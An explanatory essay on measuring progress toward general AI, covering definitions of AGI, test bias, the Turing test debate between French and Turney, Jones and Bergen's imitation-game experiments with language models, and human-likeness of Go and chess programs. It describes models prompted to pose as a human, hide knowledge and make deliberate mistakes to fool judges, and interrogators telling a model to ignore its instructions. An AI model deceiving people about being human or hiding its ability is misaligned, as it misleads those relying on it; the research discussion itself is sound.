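# Measuring progress toward general AI in systems that do not think like humans

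## What does it mean to measure general intelligence in a machine that does not think like a person?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can perform and learn across roughly the same range of tasks as people. There is no agreed test for it. Most of the tests in use compare machines with people. In the Turing test, a judge chats with a machine by text and guesses whether it is human. In other tests, a machine takes a psychological test written for people, or researchers compare its score with the average of a group of volunteers. These comparisons are fairly easy to interpret when the machine and the person go about a task in the same way. Many AI systems work quite differently, so a low or high score can come from some feature of the test that has little to do with intelligence.

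### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the framework, independently coined the term in 2001, and it became the title of a book. The book described systems with some understanding and control of themselves that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Only Gubrud's definition compares machines with humans, so definitions of the term have differed on this point from the start.

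Some later definitions make humans the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues use people more loosely, as a reference point. They would place a system along the range of scores from a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education. But they look at what a system accomplishes rather than how, and they think parts of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines.

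In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, where the four academics work, they call people paradigm cases of general intelligence but argue that many features of human cognition are products of evolution that another intelligence could do without. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) does not entail general intelligence.

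Intelligence can also be defined without reference to humans. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human-level AGI as one point on a continuum of machine intelligence, with a theoretical "Universal AI" at the far end.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general. They use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. The best chess programs play far better than Carlsen, and such programs are no longer very hard to write, so he is good at chess only in comparison with other humans. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable,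 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means. Whichever meaning is used, the chess example shows that a scale that ends at the best human's performance can stop far below the best performance possible.

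Anyone who takes humans as the standard has to say which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much the verdict can also depend on the definition of AGI. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family that counts task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or efficiency in learning new skills did not, and definitions based on replacing paid workers could not settle the matter without evidence from the labour market. Aguilera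 Briones did the scoring alone, and AI systems have improved since. But the evidence about the systems was the same for every definition, so the verdicts differed because of the definitions.

### Three senses of "human-like"

How well a machine thinks is separate from how much it thinks like a person. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls a system "human-level" if it achieves results comparable to people's and "human-like" if it uses comparable processes, and notes that a system can be either without being the other.

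A system can be "human-like" in several ways. Its training target is human-like if its developers built it to reproduce what people say or do. Its internal design is human-like if its parts correspond to a theory of the human mind. Its behaviour is human-like if it makes the errors that people make and slows down where they do. A system can be human-like in one of these ways but not in another, as the following kinds of system show.

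| Kind of system | Target | Internal design | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | How people perform mental tasks | Follows a psychological theory | Human-like on the tasks it models |
| Predictor of human choices | Decisions that people made | Anything that predicts well | Human-like where the predictions hold |
| Language model | Human text, then outputs that earn a reward | Neural network, not a theory of the mind | Human-like in some respects only |
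| Self-play game player | Winning | Often a neural network with a search procedure | Strong play that can look strange to experts |
| Theorem prover | A valid proof | Formal rules and search | Correct steps that people may find hard to follow |

A cognitive architecture is a program that implements a psychological theory, with components for functions such as memory and attention. Its makers check it against human reaction times and mistakes. Cognitive architectures and programs that predict human choices are both human-modelled systems, meaning that they are built to reproduce how people think or what they would do. A wrong answer from such a system can be a success, because if a misleading question tricks most people in an experiment, a good model of those people should give the same wrong answer.

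Game-playing systems and theorem provers have no such purpose. A self-play system improves by playing against copies of itself, and a theorem prover searches for a chain of valid steps. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, observed that many of the most successful AI systems solve problems differently from people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by examining far more positions than any human could.

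Language models fit this map badly. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, mostly written by people, so the target at this stage is human output. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The reward may depend on human raters, or on an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct. An automatic check passes any correct answer, even if a person would not have reached it that way. Neither stage copies a human education, and Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the models "learned about the world through processes unlike human learning".

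Language models can also give answers that could each have come from a person but together do not look like a human sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people.

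### Capability, performance and competence

Capability is how well a system achieves the goals of a task, whatever method it uses. Human-likeness is how closely its behaviour matches that of people, including their errors and timing. A chess program that never loses is highly capable at chess but may play very little like a person.

Capability over many tasks requires some way of adding them up. Hernández-Orallo writes the average performance of a system π on a set of problems M as

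Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here R(π, μ) is the system's result on problem μ, E is the expected value (results can vary between attempts), and p(μ) is the problem's weight in the total. Someone has to choose M and p, and that choice can determine which system scores highest. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give an example from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, which has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and they see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, finds a similar problem in tests that set a machine one task, such as making coffee. People choose tasks that they associate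 with intelligence, which biases the selection towards human-like minds.

Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is what it is able to do under fair conditions. The distinction comes from linguistics, where a tired speaker who garbles a sentence is still understood to know the grammar. Hernández-Orallo makes a related distinction between evaluating AI systems for what they do and for what they are able to do or learn, and argues that general systems should be evaluated for ability. Testers can't observe competence directly, so they infer it from performance, ideally under several different conditions.

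The inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) lists two ways a test can fall short. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the ability, as a reasoning test would if it contained only arithmetic. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the ability affects the scores, such as print too small for some candidates to read.

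### Test bias

A gap between the scores of two groups does not by itself show bias. Warne, Yoon and Price (2014), in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of “Test Bias”*, illustrate this with a questionnaire on job satisfaction. Tenured professors ought to score higher on it than medical interns who work 80 hours a week, and a questionnaire that put them level would be suspect. Bias means that test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success because they belong to different groups:

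P(correct | ability, group A) ≠ P(correct | ability, group B)

The left side is the probability that a member of group A with a given level of ability answers correctly, and the right side is the same probability for a member of group B at the same level. Testing specialists call a difference between the two on a single question differential item functioning. When it leads to a different expected score on the whole test, the NCME calls it differential test functioning. The groups can be men and women, speakers of two languages, or people and machines.

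Suppose that two systems, A and B, each solve 80% of a set of reasoning problems when the problems come in a format that suits them. A new test presents the same problems as pictures, so that the solver has to read the picture before any reasoning can start. System A reads every picture correctly. System B manages half of them, and a misread picture always leads to a wrong answer. If the misreadings fall evenly on easy and hard problems, the expected scores are:

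- System A: 1.0 × 0.8 = 80%
- System B: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

The two systems reason equally well, but B scores half as high, so the test is biased against B as a test of reasoning. Reading the picture is an auxiliary factor, something that affects the score but is not part of the ability under test. A tester who sees only the 40% score cannot distinguish B from a system that reads every picture but reasons half as well. To tell them apart, the tester would have to measure picture-reading separately or give B the problems in its own format.

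The test is biased only as a test of reasoning. If it is meant to measure whether B can work from diagrams, 40% is the right score and there is no bias. Burnell and colleagues count perception among the faculties of general intelligence, so on their view B has a real gap in its abilities, but it would be a mistake to record that gap under reasoning.

An unintended shortcut biases a test the other way. Suppose system C can solve only 40% of the problems by reasoning, but the test is multiple choice and the correct option accidentally contains a telltale phrase in half of the questions. C picks the option with the phrase whenever it occurs and reasons about the rest, so its expected score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. A person who reasons as well as C but overlooks the phrase would score 40%. C's 70% also exceeds the 40% that B scored on the picture test, although B reasons twice as well.

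Real benchmarks show large effects of this general kind. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of two language-model tests with the English originals. An average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, showed significant differential functioning against English, as did 32% in MMLU. Across both tests, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have an even chance. Warne and colleagues cite an American school test of 1,134 questions in which only 24 favoured one sex or ethnic group over another. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since professional test developers have to remove badly biased questions and the groups are of different kinds. Still, 63% of the MGSM questions shifted in Swahili, even though the mathematics is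 the same as in English.

Bias between people and machines is harder to detect than bias between languages. The usual procedures match test-takers on their total score and then compare them question by question. Warne and colleagues point out that this is circular, because one must assume the total is fair in order to check its parts. Such a procedure would match system B with solvers whose true level is 40%. If all the problems were equally hard, no single question would stand out and the test would look fair.

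Sühr and colleagues question a more basic assumption in the formula for bias, that both groups have the same ability in different amounts. They want evidence of this before anyone compares scores. Specifically, they require measurement invariance, which means that at any given level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in every group. They compare a human test given to a language model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The objection is strong for personality, and the questionnaire results above support it. It seems weaker for capability, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it. But the inference from "solved these problems" to "can reason, and so will solve others" relies on a century of evidence about people, and new evidence has to be gathered for machines.

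### Who relies on the measurements

AI laboratories use test results to decide what to work on and to advertise their systems. Researchers use them to compare methods, and governments consult them when deciding what to regulate. Aguilera Briones notes that a public verdict that AGI has arrived can change company valuations, trigger regulation and activate contractual rights.

Overestimating a system leads people to trust it with work it does badly. Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about language models and the bar exam encouraged such trust, and cite three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing AI-generated fake cases. Underestimating a system can leave a danger unaddressed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that an AI system may be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends that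 policy follow specific capabilities, in particular sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research, rather than wait for a system to cross an AGI threshold that nobody has specified.

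## What do imitation tests measure, and which systems do they favour?

A machine passes an imitation test if judges cannot tell it from a person. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed as a game in 1950. The test measures how well a machine can pass for human with a particular judge. It favours systems that learned from human language and are told to play a human character, and it works against systems that are good at something other than sounding like people.

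### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the standard version today, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine that both claim to be human, and has to pick out the person.

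The typed messages hide looks and voice, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He thought written questions could cover almost any field, and his examples include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning.

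Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what people do, and so lose the game. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that if someone builds a machine that plays the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

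### Why a one-way test cannot track progress

Turing's reply only helps with machines that pass the test. It treats passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails may be unintelligent, or it may be intelligent in a way that doesn't resemble a person.

A failure can therefore be almost no evidence that a machine is unintelligent. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a new machine is intelligent, and that an intelligent machine of this unfamiliar kind would fail the test 99% of the time, while an unintelligent one would always fail. After the machine fails, the tester should lower the estimate to 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or about 49.7%.

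The psychologist Robert French (2000) illustrated this point in *Peeking behind the screen* with an imaginary "Rock Test" for strength. Anyone who can lift a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands passes, and anyone who passes is certainly strong. But no human can do it, so everyone fails, and the test can't distinguish a champion weightlifter from a small child. A theorem prover is in a similar position in the Turing test. Even if its developers improved it until it could settle open research problems, it would still fail because it cannot chat.

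Reporting a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, could give a finer scale. That would partly answer French's earlier complaint that the test has no degrees although intelligence does. But a win rate would still be the wrong measure of progress for systems that do not think like humans. The theorem prover's win rate would stay near zero however much the prover improved. A win rate of 50% means that interrogators find the machine as convincing as the people it competes with, and a machine that is far better than people at mathematics gets no credit for the difference.

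### French's argument

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but denied that a machine could pass without having experienced the world as people do. He concluded that the test detects "culturally-oriented human intelligence" and is nearly useless as a test of intelligence in general.

He began with a story about two philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They cannot agree on a definition of flying. A thrown pebble moves through the air and a balloon stays up, but neither seems to fly, and penguins have wings and feathers but cannot fly. So the philosophers settle on a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and a candidate machine on two radar screens, and they certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly excludes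 bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps seagulls from other islands.

French then had to show that the Turing test is as strict as the Seagull Test, even though the interrogator sees only text. He proposed asking what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. He let the interrogator put the questions to a sample of people beforehand, and assumed that the interrogator, the sample and the human contestant all share a culture.

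French's first example uses associative priming. People recognise "butter" as a word faster right after seeing "bread" than right after seeing an unrelated word. The day before the test, the interrogator measures how long people take to recognise a set of words. During the test she gives both contestants the same task, and she picks as human the one whose times are closer to the previous day's averages. French argued that a machine could not work out the strength of all these associations in advance. For instance, the links between breaking eggs, mixing flour and opening an oven partly reflect the order in which people do these things when they bake a cake.

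French offered questions that look more reasonable in reply to the objection that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so the rules should forbid questions that depend on them. He asked how plausible the made-up word "Flugblogs" would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, as the name of a breakfast cereal, a computer company, or air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. French thought people would reject the cereal because the name reminds them of words like "ugh", "thug" and "blob". He thought "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear because it reminds people of "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" recalls the Ugly Duckling.

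Other questions use only ordinary words. French suggested rating dry leaves as hiding places, purses as weapons and banana splits as medicine. A definition of dry leaves does not include hiding, but someone who played in piles of them as a child makes the connection immediately. Jokes, lines of poetry and advertising slogans would work as well, because people judge them by associations they would struggle to list.

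Finally, French argued that no rule could exclude subcognitive questions while keeping the fair ones. A general test of intelligence has to examine how a contestant forms categories and draws analogies, and he held that both depend on the same network of associations. If the rules allowed only questions like the capital of France, the test would no longer measure much about intelligence. The rules also could not exclude questions that depend on having a body. French imagined a person with eyes on their knees, who would experience cycling, crawling and long trousers differently and so would answer questions about them differently. In a 2000 paper he added an experiment in which a person puts their palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and finds that they cannot separate their ring fingers. A machine without hands could not discover this by trying.

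French's conclusion about what the Turing test measures does not depend on his prediction that machines will fail it. Even if one machine learned to answer every Flugblogs question, a system that reasons well but has no feel for English nonsense words would still lose points for something other than reasoning. In the terms used earlier, human associations are an auxiliary factor, and a Turing test that depends on them is a biased test of general intelligence.

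### Turney's reply

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) agreed with French that the Turing test is too strict, but argued that a machine doesn't need to have lived a human life to answer the questions. He tried to show this with a simple program that had access only to text. The program used a search engine covering about 350 million English pages to measure how often words occur near each other on the web.

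To rate "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous actress, Turney searched for names with similar spelling near the word "actress" on pages that also contained "glamorous". The program then calculated

score = (pages with "actress" near a word starting "Flu", and "glamorous") / (pages with "actress" and "glamorous")

He used similar formulas for an accountant in a film and for a teddy bear, and converted the three scores to a scale from 1 to 10. He allowed himself only one attempt per question, to avoid adjusting the method until it gave the answers he wanted.

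| Name | Matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flugly, glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| Flugly, film accountant | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| Flugly, teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

The order agreed with French's own. The program also rated coconut shells above radios and radios above banana peels as musical instruments, and gave newly cut grass and fresh bread the highest ratings for smell. Turney's only evidence that people would answer similarly was an informal survey. Some of the agreement was accidental. The only page that matched for the actress was about an advertising campaign by milk processors and contained the word "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a 5 for smell because the searches found nothing and 5 was the default.

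French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on new questions, and it did badly. When 26 students rated lawyers as various things, they put "slimeballs" near the top, but the program put it at the bottom, just below "kangaroos". The program also rated ten men's and ten women's names as names for a mother, and "John" came first. Its ratings of the names for mothers and for fathers were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), because the words "mother" and "father" tend to occur together.

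These results show that counting nearby words is too crude a method, not that text lacks the information. A better method might extract from the same pages the fact that mothers are women. Turney had suggested that human writing contains a good deal of subcognitive knowledge, and large language models later provided a much stronger test of that idea.

French and Labiouse's second argument would apply to any program. An interrogator could try out her questions on the program before the test and keep only those it doesn't answer like a person. She could go on identifying it as a machine until no such questions were left. This works well for detecting machines, but it makes the test even less useful as a measure of intelligence. The interrogator would be choosing questions because the machine answers them differently from people, whether or not the differences matter.

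### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran Turing's imitation game with language models. They published the results as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students for one study and, for a second, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

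Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes before deciding which was the person. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Jones and Bergen tested four systems. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are language models from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B is one from Meta. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that produces replies from simple hand-written rules. They included it to check that the interrogators were paying attention, since interrogators who guessed at random would also give a machine a win rate of 50%.

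The study tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied some recent news and details of the game. The persona version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study tested GPT-4o with only the basic version. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

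| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it competed with in both groups. LLaMa with the persona did better than people in the Prolific group, and there was no significant difference in the student group.

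Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Interrogators still could not pick out the language models, although they exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games.

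In these studies, a system passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is somewhat forgiving, because a real difference may go undetected in a small number of games. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the basic instructions won 32 of 76 games, which was not significantly below half. Among the students, its win rate was 28%, significantly below half. So the same model with almost the same instructions passed with one set of judges and failed with another. The persona result for GPT-4.5 is more secure, because its win rate was significantly above half in both groups.

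### Does passing require a human life?

The experiments are evidence against French's premise that only something with human experience could pass. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that interrogators asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models can imitate answers to such questions relatively easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

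French had already moved some way towards this view in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), where he accepted that a computer with enough recorded data about people's lives might answer many questions about their reactions and feelings. He still expected no machine to pass the test in the foreseeable future, because some odd fact about human bodies or minds would always trip it up. He thought researchers should stop trying to build machines that could pass.

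Jones and Bergen's interrogators were ordinary people who made up their questions as they went along. The expert French had in mind would have prepared by polling hundreds of people or timing their responses to words such as "bread" and "butter", and might well have identified the same models as machines. But it is no longer plausible that a machine that learned only from text would be unable to answer questions about teddy bears and wet towels.

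There is also a statistical problem with French's method of comparing the contestants with an average. Suppose people's ratings on a question vary around the average with variance σ², and a machine always misses the average by an amount b. Over a long list of similar questions, the typical squared distance from the averages will be

human contestant: σ²
machine: b²

The machine will look more human than the human whenever b² is smaller than σ². If people typically differ from the average by 2 points on a ten-point scale and the machine misses it by 1, the interrogator will choose the machine. A system trained on the writing of millions of people may be good at estimating averages. A careful interrogator could look for answers that are suspiciously average, or for inconsistent answers like those models gave to the personality questionnaire described earlier. But then she would be looking for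 any statistical difference from people, and the test would measure intelligence even less.

### Instructions and the result for ELIZA

The persona instructions raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. The underlying models did not change, so the increases cannot reflect a gain in general ability.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for instructions does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some programming and developers could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also point out that superficial tricks cannot fully explain a win, because a model has to seem more human than the person in the other chat. These arguments are a reasonable defence of the claim that the models can imitate people, but they give less support to the claim that the win rate measures intelligence, since the winning and losing versions of GPT-4.5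 have the same knowledge and reasoning to draw on.

The basic instructions revealed a limitation in the models, which were told to seem human but did not work out how. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". An experimenter can use the basic instructions to measure that skill and the persona to measure how well a model can imitate people, but a single score for GPT-4.5 would mix up the two.

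ELIZA's score is harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%, a difference that was not significant. Yet GPT-4o would score far higher on almost any test of capability, because it can write working programs and explain them in several languages, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions.

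Some interrogators may have been careless, but many who judged ELIZA to be the human said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. ELIZA did not fit their idea of a modern chatbot, while GPT-4o, with no persona to disguise it, presumably did. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a contestant matches the interrogator's idea of a person and differs from their idea of a machine. That explains how GPT-4.5 could be judged human more often than real people were. It also means that scores may change when the public gets used to a new style of chatbot, even if the tested systems stay the same.

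A short chat with an ordinary judge is a fairly direct test of whether a chatbot could impersonate a stranger online, for fraud or political persuasion. Passing it is much weaker evidence that AGI has already arrived, as Chen and colleagues claim, because eight messages cover very little of what people can do.

A stricter test would make a pass stronger evidence of intelligence, but it would also fail more contestants who are intelligent. French acknowledged that his version would reject many intelligent people, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities. Such a test might still satisfy Turing's condition that whatever passes is intelligent, but it would be no better than the Rock Test for comparing the contestants who fail.

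### Hiding speed and knowledge

A machine can also fail the Turing test by being too good. If it instantly gives the correct product of two nine-digit numbers, the interrogator will know it is a machine. Turing proposed that the machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. One of his sample exchanges includes such a mistake, where the contestant is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about 30 seconds and replies 105621, which is too low by 100.

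The language models needed similar disguises. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier account of the five-minute games, describes persona instructions that told the model it was 19 years old and did not have "expansive world knowledge". The software also delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a full 300-character message would take around a minute and a half to arrive. Without the delay, the interrogator could have identified the machine by its speed alone.

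The interrogators treated ignorance as a sign of humanity, often correctly. Decisions based on a contestant's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

This puts a ceiling on what the test can record. Suppose people get 60% of a set of sums right under the conditions of the game. A machine that can solve 70% and a machine that can solve all of them both need to score about 60%. To pass, any machine at or above human level has to show the interrogator human accuracy, which hides its true accuracy. A machine that doesn't hide its ability will do worse at the game as its arithmetic improves.

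Making convincing mistakes takes some skill. Turing noticed that a faulty machine might give itself away by making the wrong sort of mistake. People forget to carry a digit more often than they give a random number, and a machine's errors have to follow the same pattern. So a system trained to imitate human moves and errors has an advantage in an imitation test over a stronger one trained only to be right. Predicting people is a real ability, but few users would want it in a calculator. French asked in 2012 whether anyone needs computers that misspell words or add incorrectly to fool people.

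### Is open-ended questioning worth keeping?

The best argument for the Turing test is that it is hard to prepare for. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a fixed benchmark, and the model may then score well through memory or shortcuts. An interrogator can ask about anything, notice a weak answer and follow up on it.

Turing compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. In his example, an examiner questions a contestant whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the contestant says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the contestant says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the contestant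 replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Someone who had only memorised the poem would soon run out of answers. French's endless supply of questions also supports this argument, because a developer cannot write all the answers in advance.

The interrogators made little use of this freedom. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% included small talk about things like jobs and daily activities, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their decisions, they most often mentioned the contestant's style of language. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. These are clever ways to detect a language model, but they don't test its understanding.

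The participants had no training and no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert interrogators, incentives and practice with feedback, which would probably make machines easier to catch. It is less clear that these changes would make the results a better measure of ability, since an expert who wants to win will still look for whatever separates machines from people.

Examiners can ask open questions without requiring the machine to imitate a human. Turing noted that an oral examination is his game without the second contestant. The examiner can know that the candidate is a machine and judge whether its answers are correct, relevant and consistent under further questioning. The machine then doesn't need to delay its answers or make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. French imagined a computer that admits that it is a computer, asks to be excused from questions about falling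 off a bicycle, and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis.

An open examination of this kind is harder to mark than Turing's game. In the game, the interrogator only has to say which contestant is human, and the researcher can check the answer. An examiner has to decide what counts as a good answer, and may be swayed by fluent writing, just as Jones and Bergen's interrogators were swayed by slang and typing errors. The examiner can often check a proof or a computer program directly, but may have only other people's opinions to rely on when marking a judgement about poetry. A theorem prover would still get no marks if it could not hold a conversation.

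## Do machines become more human-like as they become more capable?

A test of human-likeness could still track progress if stronger systems were always more human-like than weaker ones. Researchers can check this by ranking the same systems by capability and by human-likeness in fields where they can measure both. In board games, image recognition and reading, the two rankings often agree while the systems are weak. They tend to differ once systems approach or pass human level, or when the comparison includes systems with different training targets.

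### Go and chess

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and random moves. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

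To find out what human examples would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a large collection of human games. When both networks were tested on games between professionals, the human-trained network ranked the professional's move first in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program played much better, and overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

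AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, after it had learned ideas that people find more advanced.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) made a similar comparison in chess, testing three kinds of program on human games from the website Lichess. Stockfish is a traditional engine that searches through continuations and scores them with rules written by experts. Leela is an open-source program that learned by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero. The researchers built the third, Maia, by training a network like Leela's to predict the next move in human games. They made nine versions, one for each band of players from about 1100 to 1900 on the Lichess rating scale, where the average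 is 1525.

The table gives both measures for the two games. The Go figures are for moves by professionals, and the chess figures are for the band of Lichess players whose moves each program predicted best.

| System | Goal | Human moves matched | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go network trained on human games | Predict people | 54.3% | Lost to AlphaGo Zero after a day of self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Win | 49.0% | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
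| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Win | 51.3% | Beat the best earlier program 89–11 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | Predict people | 52.9% | Far below the two engines |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Win | 46.0% | Superhuman |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | Win | 41.1% | Strongest engine in the study |

The three chess programs rank in opposite orders on the two measures, partly because of search. Looking ahead is crucial to the strength of programs like Leela, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia look ahead, it became 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves.

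Within a single family of programs, however, stronger versions matched human moves more often. The weakest Leela in the study matched at most 26.3% of human moves, and the figure rose steadily to 46.0% for the strongest. AlphaGo Zero also matched more professional moves after 40 days of training with a larger network than after three days with a smaller one. An untrained network plays at random, which people rarely do, so almost any early improvement makes its play more human. Many good moves, such as recapturing a piece, are also obvious to everyone.

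Chess websites have long made engines easier to beat by limiting how far they search. This limit made Stockfish lose more often, but it did not make it play like a weak human. Stockfish matched 39.1% of human moves at a search depth of one, 35.4% at a depth of five and 41.1% at a depth of fifteen. The strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

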